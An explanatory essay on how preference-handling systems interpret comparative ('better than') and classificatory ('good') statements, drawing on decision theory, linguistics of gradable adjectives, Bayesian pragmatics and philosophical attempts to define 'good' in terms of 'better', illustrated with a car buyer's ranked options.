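# Learning what a user wants from "better than" and "good": comparative and classificatory preference statements

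## Two kinds of preference statement and what a system does with them

A preference statement is a sentence in which a person says what she wants or how she ranks the options. Shopping sites, search engines, personal assistants and robots act on such statements. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call collecting, storing and using them "preference handling". The statements come in a few basic forms, and what a system may conclude from a statement depends on its form.

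Suppose a woman buying a car types four sentences to an online assistant: "This new automatic compact is better than that new automatic SUV." "I prefer compact cars to SUVs." "That used automatic compact is good." "I like new cars." The first two statements are dyadic, or comparative, because they rank one thing against another. The last two are monadic, or classificatory, because they evaluate a thing without naming another to compare it with. The terms are those of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In *Exclusionary Preferences*, a chapter of a book first published in 2001, Hansson (2009) classes "better", "worse" and "equal in value to" as dyadic and "good", "very bad" and "worst" as monadic.

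Her sentences differ in scope as well. A specific statement is about single items, with every detail filled in, like the cars on her screen. A generalising statement is about kinds or features, so it bears on many cars at once. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Specific | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Dyadic | "This new automatic compact is better than that new automatic SUV." | "I prefer compact cars to SUVs." |
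| Monadic | "That used automatic compact is good." | "I like new cars." |

"I want a car like this, but in blue" doesn't contain "better", but Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, a 2009 tutorial for AI researchers, group it with the specific comparisons because it ranks one complete car above another. A few sentences fall outside the table. Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, mention comparisons of comparisons, as when someone prefers apples to oranges more than she prefers peaches to apricots.

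In *What is a decision problem?*, Colorni and Tsoukiàs point out that nobody can call an option "nice" without having settled what "nice" means, and that this meaning has to come from outside the set of options. They therefore treat a comparative statement as a relation between two options, and a monadic statement (they say "absolute"), which names only one option, as a relation between that option and a norm, standard or threshold. When the buyer calls the used compact good, she places it above a threshold she has not told the assistant, and that threshold may shift with the cars she has in mind.

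### Outcomes, rankings and numbers

An outcome is one complete option the user could get, and attributes are the features that describe it. Suppose car buyers care about three attributes: whether a car is compact or an SUV, new or used, and automatic or manual. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes.

A preference relation is a user's ranking of the outcomes. Logicians usually define it from a single notion, "at least as good as", which they call weak preference and write ≽. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the user strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is indifferent, written A ∼ B. If neither holds, her ranking is incomplete. Most writers also require the relation to be transitive, meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

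The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives three reasons why a ranking can have gaps. The user may not have thought about the pair yet, though a little reflection would reveal her preference. She may not have formed a preference, so that reflection could lead her to either answer. Or the options may differ in ways she cannot compare, as when someone has to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Gaps are often harmless, since a buyer who knows her favourite has no need to rank the rest. But a gap is not indifference, and *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) uses separate symbols for the two. An assistant can safely choose at random between two cars if the buyer is indifferent, but it should probably ask if she has never ranked them.

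A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for what the user prefers. In symbols, u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. A function of this kind exists only for a complete and transitive ranking. (Brafman and Domshlak call it a value function and reserve "utility function" for choices between gambles, where the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order.) Here are the eight cars with the utilities of two users, both of whom call a car good when its utility is above 4.5:

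| Car | User One | User Two |
|---|---|---|
| New automatic compact | 9 (good) | 9 (good) |
| New manual compact | 7 (good) | 7 (good) |
| Used automatic compact | 5 (good) | 1 |
| Used manual compact | 3 | 0 |
| New automatic SUV | 6 (good) | 6 (good) |
| New manual SUV | 4 | 5 (good) |
| Used automatic SUV | 2 | 3 |
| Used manual SUV | 0 | 2 |

User One, the woman with the four sentences, prefers a compact to an SUV whenever the two cars are otherwise alike. User Two agrees with her about new cars but prefers the SUV among used ones, perhaps because he expects an old SUV to last longer than an old compact. Both prefer new to used and automatic to manual, other things being equal.

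The ranking determines only the order of the utilities. If we square all of User One's utilities, they become 81, 49, 25, 9, 36, 16, 4 and 0, and every car keeps its place, but the gaps change. Her two new compacts were 2 points apart, as were her two used SUVs; after squaring, the compacts are 32 points apart and the SUVs 4. Both sets of gaps fit her ranking equally well, so a system that has learned only the ranking should not draw conclusions from them. We must also raise her standard for "good" from 4.5 to 20.25, so that the same four cars pass.

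User One's column also shows how "better" differs from "good". She ranks the used manual compact (3) above the used automatic SUV (2) but would call neither good. The new automatic compact (9) and the used automatic compact (5) are both good, but she much prefers the new one, if "much" can mean that two other cars rank between them.

Each kind of statement leaves some of the user's preferences unknown. Eight cars make 28 pairs. If User One sorts them into four good and four not good, by one fixed standard, the assistant can rank each good car above each of the others. That settles 16 pairs and leaves 12 open, including all the pairs among the cars she would consider buying. If she instead gives a complete ranking, all 28 pairs are settled, but the line between good and not good could fall in any of nine places, from above the top car to below the bottom one. An assistant with only her comparisons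 could find the best car on a lot with no good ones, but it could not know that she would rather buy nothing.

### From a sentence to a recommendation

Brafman and Domshlak divide preference handling into five parts. The model is what the designers want the system to get right, in this case the user's ranking of the eight cars. Queries are the questions that someone will put to the model: which car is best, which is best among those in stock, whether this one beats that one. Hardly anyone will type out a whole ranking, so the system needs a language, a stock of statements that describe rankings indirectly. Interpretation turns a set of statements in that language into a ranking, or into limits on what the ranking can be. Algorithms then compute the answers to the queries. (Later in the tutorial Brafman and Domshlak add the data structure in which the system stores what it has learned.)

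Designers can make interpretation trivial by having every user assign a number to every car. The system then only has to compare the numbers, but the user does all the work. If she can use ordinary sentences instead, she has less to do, and the system has to infer what she meant from what she said.

Colorni and Tsoukiàs show why that step matters with the example of a gambler who says that one horse is better than another. He may mean that it is better whoever rides it and whatever the weather. In that case, the first horse ridden by Paul in the rain beats the second ridden by John on a dry day. Or he may mean that it is better with the same jockey in the same weather, and then we can't infer which horse is better when Paul rides the first in the rain and John rides the second on a dry day. An analyst who picks the wrong meaning will recommend bets that the gambler never endorsed.

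The same can happen to User One. Suppose the assistant's designers take "I prefer compact cars to SUVs" to mean that every compact beats every SUV. Asked for the best of all eight cars, the assistant may well offer the new automatic compact, which is her favourite. But if the only compact left is used and manual, the assistant will rank that car (3) above a new automatic SUV (6).

A wrong interpretation of a user's statements is usually harder to notice than other faults in the system. If her statements contradict each other, the algorithms can detect a cycle in which some car ranks above itself, and the assistant can ask her which statement to drop. If an algorithm is slow, users notice the wait. But a wrong interpretation can be consistent, and the algorithms will then answer every query correctly for a ranking that is not hers. The system receives no sign of the error unless she objects,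 and a buyer who trusts the assistant may not object.

### Why ask for sentences and not numbers

Asking users for numbers instead of preference statements might work for eight cars. But ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, and a real database of used cars has more attributes, many with more than two values. Numbers are also hard to find by introspection, according to Brafman and Domshlak, who observe that people say "I like vanilla" every day but not that vanilla is worth $5.20 to them. *CP-nets* (2011), a paper that Boutilier, Brafman, Domshlak, Hoos and Poole first published in 2004, states that typical users may be unable to offer much beyond qualitative rankings of a fairly narrow set of outcomes.

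How much a designer can ask of users depends on the setting. A shopper on a website will give little time and accept no training. Someone configuring a system she will use for years may accept a more technical language. For large decisions with uncertain results, a professional analyst can work with the client to elicit numbers carefully. Brafman and Domshlak want the language for lay users to be easy to think in, reasonably easy to interpret, quick to use, and efficient for the system to answer queries from. They think only qualitative statements can meet these demands. Such statements are still difficult to work with, because people contradict themselves and a learner has to allow for noise in their answers.

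Qualitative statements that generalise order far more pairs than those about specific items. When User One ranks one new automatic compact above one new automatic SUV, she orders one pair out of 28. "I prefer compact cars to SUVs" orders at least four pairs on the cautious reading, which compares only cars alike in age and gearbox, and sixteen if she means every compact and every SUV. The advantage grows with the number of attributes. With ten, the same statement orders 512 pairs even on the cautious reading.

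A generalisation about kinds of car covers more cars than a comparison of two complete outcomes, but its meaning is less clear. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, call a comparison of two complete outcomes unproblematic because it corresponds directly to one entry in the ranking. A comparison of kinds mentions only some attributes, so somebody has to decide which complete cars it compares. Domshlak and Joachims doubt that there can be an agreed answer. Monadic generalisations, such as "I like new cars", have the same weakness. User One cannot mean that she finds every new car good, because she rates the new manual SUV only 4, but User Two could mean that.

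Domshlak and Joachims tried to measure how much generalising statements help, using film ratings on a six-point scale. They took the 45 users who had rated the most films and drew 500 ratings from each. Because each rating covered a single film, they ran a rule-learning program on pairs of each user's films and treated each resulting rule as a statement by that user. One rule amounted to preferring 1980s thrillers to non-classic horror films. They then built a utility function for each user and measured how often it put two films in the wrong order; guessing would be wrong half the time. The error rate fell to about 27% with generalising statements and stayed higher with statements about single pairs of films.

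The result favours general statements, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. Each rule summarised a large body of ratings, up to 124,750 pairs per user, and no viewer had to think of it or phrase it. The rules also had a fixed logical form, so the system faced no uncertainty about what a person means by a general remark. People describing their own taste in films might do worse than a program that has processed all their ratings.

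### From logic to AI

Philosophers were working on general comparisons well before AI researchers took them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), by Fenrong Liu and Leon van der Torre, gives the usual starting point as Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957), which added "better" and "equally as good as" to ordinary propositional logic and gave rules for reasoning with them. Georg Henrik von Wright followed in 1963 with *The Logic of Preference*, in which a preference for one state of affairs over another holds only with everything else kept constant. AI researchers at first had little use for this work because they gave their programs goals, which are either met or missed. Brafman and Domshlak explain that goals stopped being enough because a user who does not know what is available will ask for something impossible and get nothing, or ask for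 too little and miss something better. In the early 1990s Jon Doyle, Michael Wellman and others brought the "all else being equal" idea into AI, and *CP-nets* later turned it into a diagram that a computer can reason with. By the winter of 2008 there was enough work to fill a special issue, AI Magazine's *Vol. 29 No. 4* (2009). The philosophers and the computer scientists still had little to do with each other, according to Bienvenu and colleagues, who in 2010 showed that CP-nets and several similar languages are fragments of a single logic, which they had built partly from von Wright's.

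## What "good" means when a user says it

Linguists call adjectives such as "tall", "expensive" and "good" gradable, because things can have the property to a greater or lesser degree. On the usual analysis, which the linguist Christopher Kennedy, in *Modes of Comparison*, sets out, a gradable adjective places each object on a scale. "Tall" assigns Kim a height and "expensive" assigns a coffee a price. The comparative form needs only the scale. "Kim is taller than Lee" is true if

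height(Kim) > height(Lee).

The plain form, which linguists call the positive form, mentions nobody else's height, so the context has to supply something to measure Kim against. "Kim is tall" is true if

height(Kim) ≥ s,

where s is the standard. Kennedy's example of how s moves is "The coffee in Rome is expensive". It may be true in a conversation about the cost of living in various Italian cities and false when the speakers are comparing Rome with Chicago, although the price of the coffee is the same. Kennedy proposes that the standard is the lowest degree at which a thing stands out in the context. The things it has to stand out from are its comparison class.

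When the scale is utility instead of height, a listener who hears "this compact is good" knows neither the car's utility nor the buyer's standard for "good."

Speakers can also use the positive form to compare. "Compared to Lee, Kim is tall" limits the comparison class to two people. Kennedy assumes that a standard always has something in its class above it and something below, so the sentence implies that Kim is taller than Lee, but not that Kim is tall. "Compared to that SUV, this one is good" should work the same way, which makes it a dyadic statement even though it uses "good". Some languages seem to rely on such devices. To say that the Queen Mary is bigger than the Aquitania, a Samoan speaker says in effect that the Queen Mary is big and the Aquitania is small. The Javanese for "meat is better than fish" uses the plain word for "good". In a survey that Kennedy cites, 32 of 108 languages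 had no visible comparative marking. A program that sorted statements by looking for a word like "better" would make mistakes in many of those languages.

### Good as what?

Whether Kim counts as tall depends on whether we compare her with jockeys or basketball players, but we measure her height in both cases. With "good", the noun it describes can also change what we measure.

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach distinguishes predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative because calling something a red book makes two separate claims, that it is a book and that it is red. An attributive adjective can't be separated from its noun in this way, and Geach held that "good" is attributive. Hansson (2002), in *The dual nature of technological concepts*, gives an example that shows why: "She is a good engineer but a bad mother." If "good" and "bad" could be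 separated from their nouns, the woman would be both simply good and simply bad.

Not every use fits Geach's view. Someone who calls a nuclear missile bad may well think it is an excellent missile. Hansson also allows evaluations from a stated viewpoint ("morally good") and some with no stated criteria ("Her decision was very good"), but suspects that many evaluations without stated criteria have an implicit category, so that the decision is good as a decision. When a car buyer says "good", there is nearly always an implicit category.

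According to Hansson, a viewpoint such as ethics usually gives a single dimension, while a category brings a set of criteria that may be long and is probably incomplete. Most people would not list "does not leak toxic substances" among their criteria for a good camera, but they would add it if they came across a camera that leaked. Similarly, a buyer can add criteria as she looks at cars, so if she called a car "good" last week, that judgment may not reflect criteria she has added since.

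The user then has to combine the criteria into one verdict. *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement* (Rast 2024) compares two knives, one with the sharper blade and the other with the better handle. If the scores are added, a knife that scores 3 for its handle and 5 for its blade is as good as one that scores 5 and 3. But any difference in sharpness may outweigh any difference in the handles, two features may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, or the knives may not be comparable. User One adds her utilities, which are 3 points for a compact car, 4 for a new one and 2 for an automatic. Her standard for a good car is 4.5, so any two of these features lift a car above it and no single one does. When she calls a car good, a friend who knows her tastes can conclude that it has at least two of the three features, but not which two.

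A judgment about something in one category does not always hold in a broader or narrower category. Hansson's rule is that something good in the narrower category is also good in the broader one if the narrower category only specifies the function more precisely. A good compass saw is therefore a good saw, but a good cheap saw may not be, because being cheap is not part of a saw's function. The rule does not hold for "bad", since a bad flutist who plays the harp well is not a bad musician.

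"Used" works like "cheap". User Two scores the four used cars 3, 2, 1 and 0. He might well call the used automatic SUV, at 3, a good used car, though none of the four meets his standard of 4.5 for a good car. It is less clear how to treat "SUV". If it names a car with a more specific function, Hansson's rule makes every good SUV a good car. But User One could call the new manual SUV good for an SUV because it ranks second of the four SUVs, and its score of 4 would still fall short of her standard for cars. The rule seems to fit shared standards for a kind of tool better than it fits what one buyer wants.

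Changing the category can also change how things rank. If User One ranks used cars by the same criteria as all cars, the word "used" changes only her standard for "good". But Hansson mentions a musician who may be one of the world's best without being one of its best pianists, because she is an outstanding violinist who also plays the piano. Similarly, a buyer who says "good car for a learner" may be judging by different criteria from those she uses to choose her own car, so an assistant should not combine the two judgments in one ranking.

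### Inferring the standard from the decision to speak

If context sets the standard, a hearer needs some way to work it out. Semanticists have mostly not explained how, according to *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter that applies Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman's answer to the word "expensive". In their three-layer account, the hearer infers the standard together with the item's degree.

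The first is an imagined literal listener, who knows the standard and, on hearing "good", rules out everything below it. The second is a speaker who wants this listener to identify the item's degree and also wants to save effort. The speaker chooses between the remark and silence with probabilities proportional to

exp(α × (ln L − cost)),

where L is the probability that the literal listener would give to the true degree, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the more useful option. The third layer is the actual hearer, who reasons backwards from the remark with Bayes' rule:

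P(degree, standard | "good") ∝ P(degree) × P(standard) × P(speaker says "good" | degree, standard).

Suppose User One sends a friend the message "This car is good". The friend knows how much she likes each of the eight cars but cannot see which one she means. To begin with, each car is equally likely. So is each of eight standards, from one that only her favourite meets to one that all eight meet. If k cars count as good, the remark narrows the field to k, and a literal listener gives the right car a probability of 1/k. Silence leaves it at 1/8. Set α to 2 and the cost of speaking to ln 2, which has the effect of halving L. The chance that she speaks up about a car that meets the standard is then

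(1/2k)² ÷ [(1/2k)² + (1/8)²] = 16 ÷ (16 + k²).

To find each standard's probability after the message, the friend multiplies this chance by k, the number of cars she could be talking about, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Cars that count as good | Lowest utility among them | Chance that she speaks up about one of them | Probability of this standard after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 94% | 7% |
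| 2 | 7 | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 64% | 14% |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 4 | 39% | 14% |
| 6 | 3 | 31% | 14% |
| 7 | 2 | 25% | 13% |
| 8 | 0 | 20% | 12% |

The most likely standard is the one that four cars meet, and those are the four that User One actually calls good. But it is only slightly more likely than the next, so the friend has learned little about her standard from one remark (the standard's average is now 4.3). The friend has learned more about the car. The chance that it is her favourite has risen from 12.5% to 30% and its expected utility from 4.5 to 6.4, while the chance that it is her least favourite has fallen to about 1.5%.

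Much of this comes from her choice to speak. Suppose the friend had instead asked "Is it good?" and she had to answer truthfully. A laxer standard would make a "yes" more likely, so the most likely standard becomes the one that all eight cars meet. The average standard falls to 3.1 and the car's expected utility to 5.9. An assistant that makes its users rate every item is like the friend who asks, and should probably infer less from "good" than a friend who hears the word unprompted.

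Suppose both of them know that she is looking only at used cars, whose utilities are 5, 3, 2 and 0. If she says nothing, four possibilities remain, so the same formula gives 4 ÷ (4 + k²) for the chance that she speaks. The most likely standard is now 3, which two of the four cars meet, and the average standard drops from 4.3 to 2.5. The used manual compact now probably counts as "good". The car she means has an expected utility of 3.7, well above the 2.5 of an average used car but below the 4.5 that the friend would have expected of a random car from all eight before any message.

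These figures depend on settings chosen by hand. If the model had no penalty for speaking, the most likely standard would again be the one that every car meets. The example also assumes that the friend already knows User One's utilities, which an assistant does not. An assistant could start from the spread of other buyers' utilities, but its estimate of her standard would be accurate only to the extent that her utilities resemble theirs.

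### How people fill in the comparison class

The friend knew which cars were under discussion, but a hearer usually has to infer the comparison class too. *Warm (for Winter)* (Tessler and Goodman, 2022) extends the model to cover this. The literal listener now averages over all possible standards, and the actual hearer infers both the degree and the comparison class by considering which class would have made the remark worth making. Basketball players are mostly tall for people, so calling one "tall" probably means tall for a person, while calling one "short" probably means short for a basketball player. The reverse is true for jockeys, who are mostly short for people.

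To test this, Tessler and Goodman recruited 837 people online and kept the 750 who passed a warm-up question and a memory check. In each of 36 trials, participants read a line of context ("John sees a basketball player"), then a remark ("Mary says: 'They're tall'"), and completed the sentence "They're tall relative to other ___". The 540 items paired each of 270 kinds of thing with two opposite adjectives. The kinds came in sets of three that ran from low to high on a scale, such as jockeys, golfers and basketball players for height.

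Participants repeated the narrow category (basketball players) in 59.7% of the 26,317 usable answers. Most of the other answers gave a broader category, such as people. The choice shifted as the model predicts. For kinds at the high end of a scale, participants gave the narrow category more often after the negative adjective than after the positive one (regression coefficient 1.41, 95% credible interval 1.12 to 1.70). The effect reversed for kinds at the low end (−1.20, interval −1.51 to −0.90) and was absent for those in the middle. A simpler model, in which the hearer does not reason about a speaker, predicts the opposite pattern.

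Tessler and Goodman's model gets the direction right, but it needs more information to predict particular answers. When it treated all classes as equally likely beforehand, it explained only about 14% of the variation between items. Adding a preference for everyday categories ("dog" rather than "poodle" or "animal") raised this to 71%, and adding how often people use each word raised it to 77%. So reasoning about what is worth mentioning shifts people's answers, but most of the differences between items come from which categories people find natural. About 15% of the answers named neither the narrow class nor the usual broad one. For example, some participants compared a butcher's expensive chicken with other butcher's shops rather than other meats.

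The same reasoning works for the eight cars. Suppose the friend keeps the earlier settings, treats "bad" as the mirror image of "good", and starts out thinking "for a used car" and "for a car" are equally likely. If User One calls a used car good, the friend should put about 70% on "good for a used car". If she calls it bad, the friend should put about 62% on "bad for a car". People may or may not interpret "good" this way, since Tessler and Goodman used adjectives like "heavy", "loud" and "expensive", which each have one fairly clear scale.

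A user's wording can help identify the comparison class. "That's a good used car" comes close to stating it, whereas in "That used car is good" the words "used car" may only show which car is meant. Tessler and Goodman suggest that speakers leave the class out when they expect the hearer to infer it. People who are used to human listeners will probably do the same with an assistant, even if it can't infer the class.

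### Good, good enough, liked and wanted

Even with the right category, class and standard, the assistant still has to decide whether "good" was about the buyer's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective, meaning that they belong to a person or group, and distinguishes them from claims that one thing is better than another in an impersonal sense. "Good" can express a preference or an impersonal judgment. A mechanic who says "That's a good car" may be applying the standards that most drivers share, without thinking of owning it.

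"I like it" is about the speaker. Rast argues that "chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla" rests on taste and is not strictly a value statement. If Alice says it and Bob says the reverse, they are not really disagreeing about the ice cream. If they disagreed about whether a knife is good, they would be disagreeing about the knife, and they could settle much of the dispute by checking the blade. A buyer can say without contradiction that a car is good and that she doesn't like it. "Like" is better evidence of utility for an assistant that serves one person, but "good" may be better evidence for one that recommends cars to strangers.

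A user who says "I want it" is considering price, need and what else is available, as well as how good the item is. Hansson finds it natural to say "This is a good hammer, but it is too expensive" and odd to say that a hammer is not good because it costs too much. If the utilities in the table leave out price, User One could rate a car 9 and still not want it at the dealer's price. Once she has bought the new automatic compact, she will probably not want a second one, even though it is just as good a car.

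"Good enough" has a different standard from "good". The speaker has a purpose in mind, or is tired of searching, and accepts an item that will do. If User One's car breaks down and she has to be at work on Monday, the used manual compact, at 3, may be good enough, though she would not call it good. The standard can also be higher than the one for "good", as when a good compact is not good enough for a family of seven. An assistant that records "good enough" as "good" will therefore set the user's standard for "good" too low or too high.

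### What an assistant has to guess

Suppose User One is browsing used cars and says of the used manual compact, "That one's good." Later, while browsing new cars, she says the new manual SUV isn't good. Both remarks sincerely report her own preferences. She judges the compact against other used cars, where its score of 3 is respectable, but she holds the SUV to her usual standard of 4.5, and it scores only 4.

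If the assistant stores the two remarks as "good" and "not good", it will rank the compact above the SUV, even though she prefers the SUV. It can avoid this mistake only by knowing or guessing that her comparison class changed between the two remarks. If she had compared the two cars directly, it would not have needed that information.

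## Whether "good" can be defined by "better", or "better" by "good"

The assistant doesn't have to guess at a standard when User One compares cars directly. But even if it has all her comparisons and can rank her eight cars, her line between good and not good could fall anywhere in that ranking. Philosophers who define "good" by "better" try to fix the line by ranking states of affairs, such as her owning a certain car, along with their negations, such as her not owning it. This fits ordinary speech fairly well, since people call particular states of affairs good more often than complete alternatives, as Hansson (2001) notes in *Monadic Value Predicates*.

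### Better than its negation

Albert Brogan, in *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), tried to define every other value term by means of "better". For him, "A is good" means that the existence of A is better than its non-existence, and "A is bad" means the reverse:

p is good if and only if p ≻ ¬p

p is bad if and only if ¬p ≻ p

If User One's only alternative to buying a given car is to buy nothing, the assistant needs to add only one outcome to its ranking, buying nothing. Suppose she ranks it below the used automatic compact (5) and above the new manual SUV (4). Then four cars are good in Brogan's sense, and the assistant has learned this from comparisons alone.

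The definition is harder to apply when not-p covers several outcomes. Suppose User One's employer will give her one of the eight cars. Not getting the new automatic SUV then means getting one of the other seven, and the assistant has to put a value on that. If it uses the value of the best of the seven, only her favourite car counts as good. If it uses their average, every car above 4.5 counts as good, which happens to match her own standard. But squaring her utilities changes the result, even though it preserves her ranking. The used automatic compact then scores 25, below the average of about 27.9 for the other seven, so it no longer counts as good.

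### Better than something neutral

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed a different definition in 1966. A good thing, in their words, "rates the world a plus", and being better than its negation is not enough for that. They first call a state of affairs q indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. Then

p is good if and only if there is some q such that p ≻ q and q ∼ ¬q

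p is bad if and only if there is some q such that q ≻ p and q ∼ ¬q

To see where the definitions part, suppose User One doesn't care whether a car has a clock but hates the smell of smoke. We can give each state a value that measures what it adds to a car or takes away:

| State of affairs | Its value | Value of its negation | Good for Brogan's formula | Good for Chisholm and Sosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
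| The car is new | 4 | 0 | yes | yes |
| The car has a clock | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| The car does not smell of smoke | 0 | −5 | yes | no |

The lack of a smell is better than the smell, so it passes Brogan's test for "good". But it is no better than the clock, which is indifferent, so for Chisholm and Sosa it is neutral rather than good.

Brogan would probably have agreed with them about the smoke. He thought that all negative facts that have a place on the scale of value are equal and neutral, and he applied "good" and "bad" only to positive facts. Later logicians dropped that restriction when they turned his definition into a formula. The restriction is hard to keep, because "the air in the car is fresh" sounds positive but may describe the same fact as "the car does not smell of smoke".

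The difference affects what a listener can infer. Chisholm and Sosa prove that if p is good and q is not, then p is better than q. *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (Bradley 2010) makes much use of this theorem. An assistant relies on the same principle whenever it ranks the cars a user calls good above the others. The principle fails under Brogan's formula, because the lack of a smell is good and the clock is not, yet they are equal in value. The two definitions agree if the user's ranking is complete and transitive, something indifferent exists, and the ranking obeys contraposition, which means that if p is at least as good as q, then ¬q is at least as good as ¬p. User One's ranking violates contraposition, because the clock is at least as good as the lack of a smell, but the smell is much worse than the lack of a clock.

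### Rankings with gaps

Both definitions assume that the user can rank everything. Hansson does not assume this, more because comparing options takes effort than because values conflict deeply. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Structure of Values and Norms* gives the example of a shopper who faces ten brands of ketchup and has tried only three. A realistic preference relation therefore leaves some pairs unranked.

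In *Defining "good" and "bad" in terms of "better"* (1990), Hansson therefore looks for a definition that survives gaps. He starts from a property that he calls positivity. A word has it if, whenever the word applies to p and q is at least as good as p, the word applies to q as well. "Good" and "very good" should have this property, and "bad" should have its mirror image. ("Fairly good" has neither, since a car can be too good for it.) Brogan's formula lacks positivity, because it counts the lack of a smell as good but not the equally valuable clock. Hansson's repair is to build the property in:

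p is good if and only if q ≻ ¬q for every q that is at least as good as p

When there are gaps, he also counts any q that a chain of "at least as good as" connects to p. In the table, newness passes. The lack of a smell fails because the clock is just as good as the lack of a smell and is no better than its negation. The definition also works for a user who is not indifferent to anything, whereas under Chisholm and Sosa's definition, nothing would be good for her. However, the assistant has to know how she ranks each state against its negation, and a list of comparisons between cars does not include that.

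Some philosophers' views conflict with positivity, even though it looks undeniable. Nebel (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the transitivity of better than*, examines arguments that "better than" is not transitive. These arguments typically use long series of experiences that differ in intensity and duration. When Nebel mixes good and bad experiences in one series, the same reasoning implies that a good outcome can be worse than one that is not good. Most people would take that as a reason to distrust the reasoning.

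### Gustafsson's objection

All these definitions make the meaning of "good" depend on facts about what is better than what. In *Neither 'Good' in Terms of 'Better' nor 'Better' in Terms of 'Good'* (2014), Johan Gustafsson objects that this rules out reasonable theories of value. The approach he criticizes defines "good" as "better than some indifference point", and it has to locate that point using only "better".

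We can fill in the objection with a simple hedonist, who thinks that pleasures are good, that pains are bad and that nothing else has any value. For this hedonist the absence of a pleasure is not worth zero; it has no place on the scale. It follows that

1. no pleasure is better than its absence, because the two can't be compared;
2. nothing is indifferent, because no pleasure or pain is equal in value to its negation;
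3. so nothing is good on Brogan's definition or on Chisholm and Sosa's, although the hedonist calls every pleasure good.

The hedonist may well be wrong about value, but if the definitions are correct, she is also contradicting herself, and we could refute her just by citing what "good" and "better" mean.

A defender of the definitions can accept that result. Bradley does so in replying to David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is better than pain even if nobody exists to enjoy the absence, but that pleasure is not better than its absence if the person who would have had it never exists. Bradley answers that if pleasure is good, the second claim is incoherent. On Brogan's definition, calling pleasure good means that it is better than its absence. On Chisholm and Sosa's, pleasure is good and its absence isn't, so by their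 theorem pleasure is better. Bradley adds that the reply requires only some necessary connection between the two words, so "better" need not be the more basic notion.

Gustafsson's objection succeeds against a definition that uses only the ranking of the cars. Two buyers can rank all eight alike while one calls six of them good and the other calls only one good, and neither is misusing English. Whether the objection succeeds against definitions that use negation depends on whether "this is good, but no better than its absence" is a contradiction or just an unusual opinion. It sounds like a contradiction when someone says it about a car, but it is less clearly one in a theory about people who never exist.

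Erik Carlson's *'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* (2014) offers new definitions that are meant to be compatible with every reasonable theory of value. Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, replies that they too exclude some. A ranking alone doesn't determine which things are good, so a definition must draw on something else, which some theory of value may reject. For example, defining a good thing as one that makes a whole better when added to it may exclude views like G. E. Moore's. He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and on such a view adding a good thing might make the whole worse. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that every definition will conflict with some theory of value.

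### Neither good, bad nor neutral

Gaps in a ranking cause a further problem, which Bradley mentions briefly and *The possibility of undistinguishedness* (Gustafsson 2023) develops. They cast doubt on the natural assumption that whatever has a place on the scale of value is good, bad or neutral. For example, a buyer might care about both safety and looks but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

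1. One car, N, is neutral overall.
2. Another car, M, is safer and uglier than N, by amounts that make it neither better than N, nor worse, nor equal.
3. A good car would be better than a neutral one, a bad car would be worse, and two neutral cars would be equal.
4. So M is not good, not bad and not neutral.

M still has a place on the scale, since it is clearly better than a car that is only as safe as N and even uglier than M. Gustafsson calls such things "undistinguished", and reports that Helen Yetter-Chappell suggested "meh".

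The argument is valid, but the third premise is open to question. Someone might object that neutral things form a broad band and need not be equal in value, in which case M could be neutral. Gustafsson defends the premise by arguing that a neutral thing leaves the value of the world unchanged, so all neutral things must have the same effect on it. Whether or not we call them all neutral, many films seem to be neither good nor bad, and some of those seem slightly better than others. An assistant that records "neither" as zero will wrongly treat them all as ties.

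### Ranking two good things

Brogan thought that a system could not fully work out what is better from "good" and "bad" alone. A good thing is better than an indifferent or a bad one, and an indifferent thing is better than a bad one, but the two words cannot rank a pair of good things or a pair of bad things. If User One calls her top four cars good and her bottom two bad, the assistant can order 20 of the 28 pairs. Six of the remaining eight are pairs of good cars. Brogan also thought it illegitimate to call one good thing "more good" than another, because "more good" just means "better".

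The linguist Ewan Klein, in 1980, and the logician Johan van Benthem, in 1982, found a way round this by letting "good" depend on the set of things under comparison. In van Benthem's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it,

x ≻ y if and only if x is good among {x, y} and y is not good among {x, y}.

Both of User One's new compacts are good among the eight cars. If she sees only those two, she may call the automatic good and the manual not good.

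She doesn't need to consider every pair. Suppose that her standard is always the average of the cars in front of her, and that the assistant keeps splitting the set:

| Utilities of the cars in front of her | Good | Not good |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 | 9, 7, 6, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 0 |
| 9, 7, 6, 5 | 9, 7 | 6, 5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |

One more round with the four remaining pairs completes the ranking. She has said "good" or "not good" 24 times and has never said "better". If her standard had stayed at 4.5 throughout, the assistant would have learned nothing from the later rounds.

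The method needs limits on how "good" shifts from one comparison to another. The definition alone allows a buyer to find A good beside B, B good beside C and C good beside A, with the other car not good each time. Two conditions rule out this circle. First, if a pair splits into good and not good, any larger set that contains the pair must also split. Second, if one car is good and another is not in a larger set, they must split the same way when compared alone. By the first condition, A, B and C together must split. But however they split, at least one good car will have lost its pairwise comparison with a car that is not good in the set of three, and the second condition forbids that.

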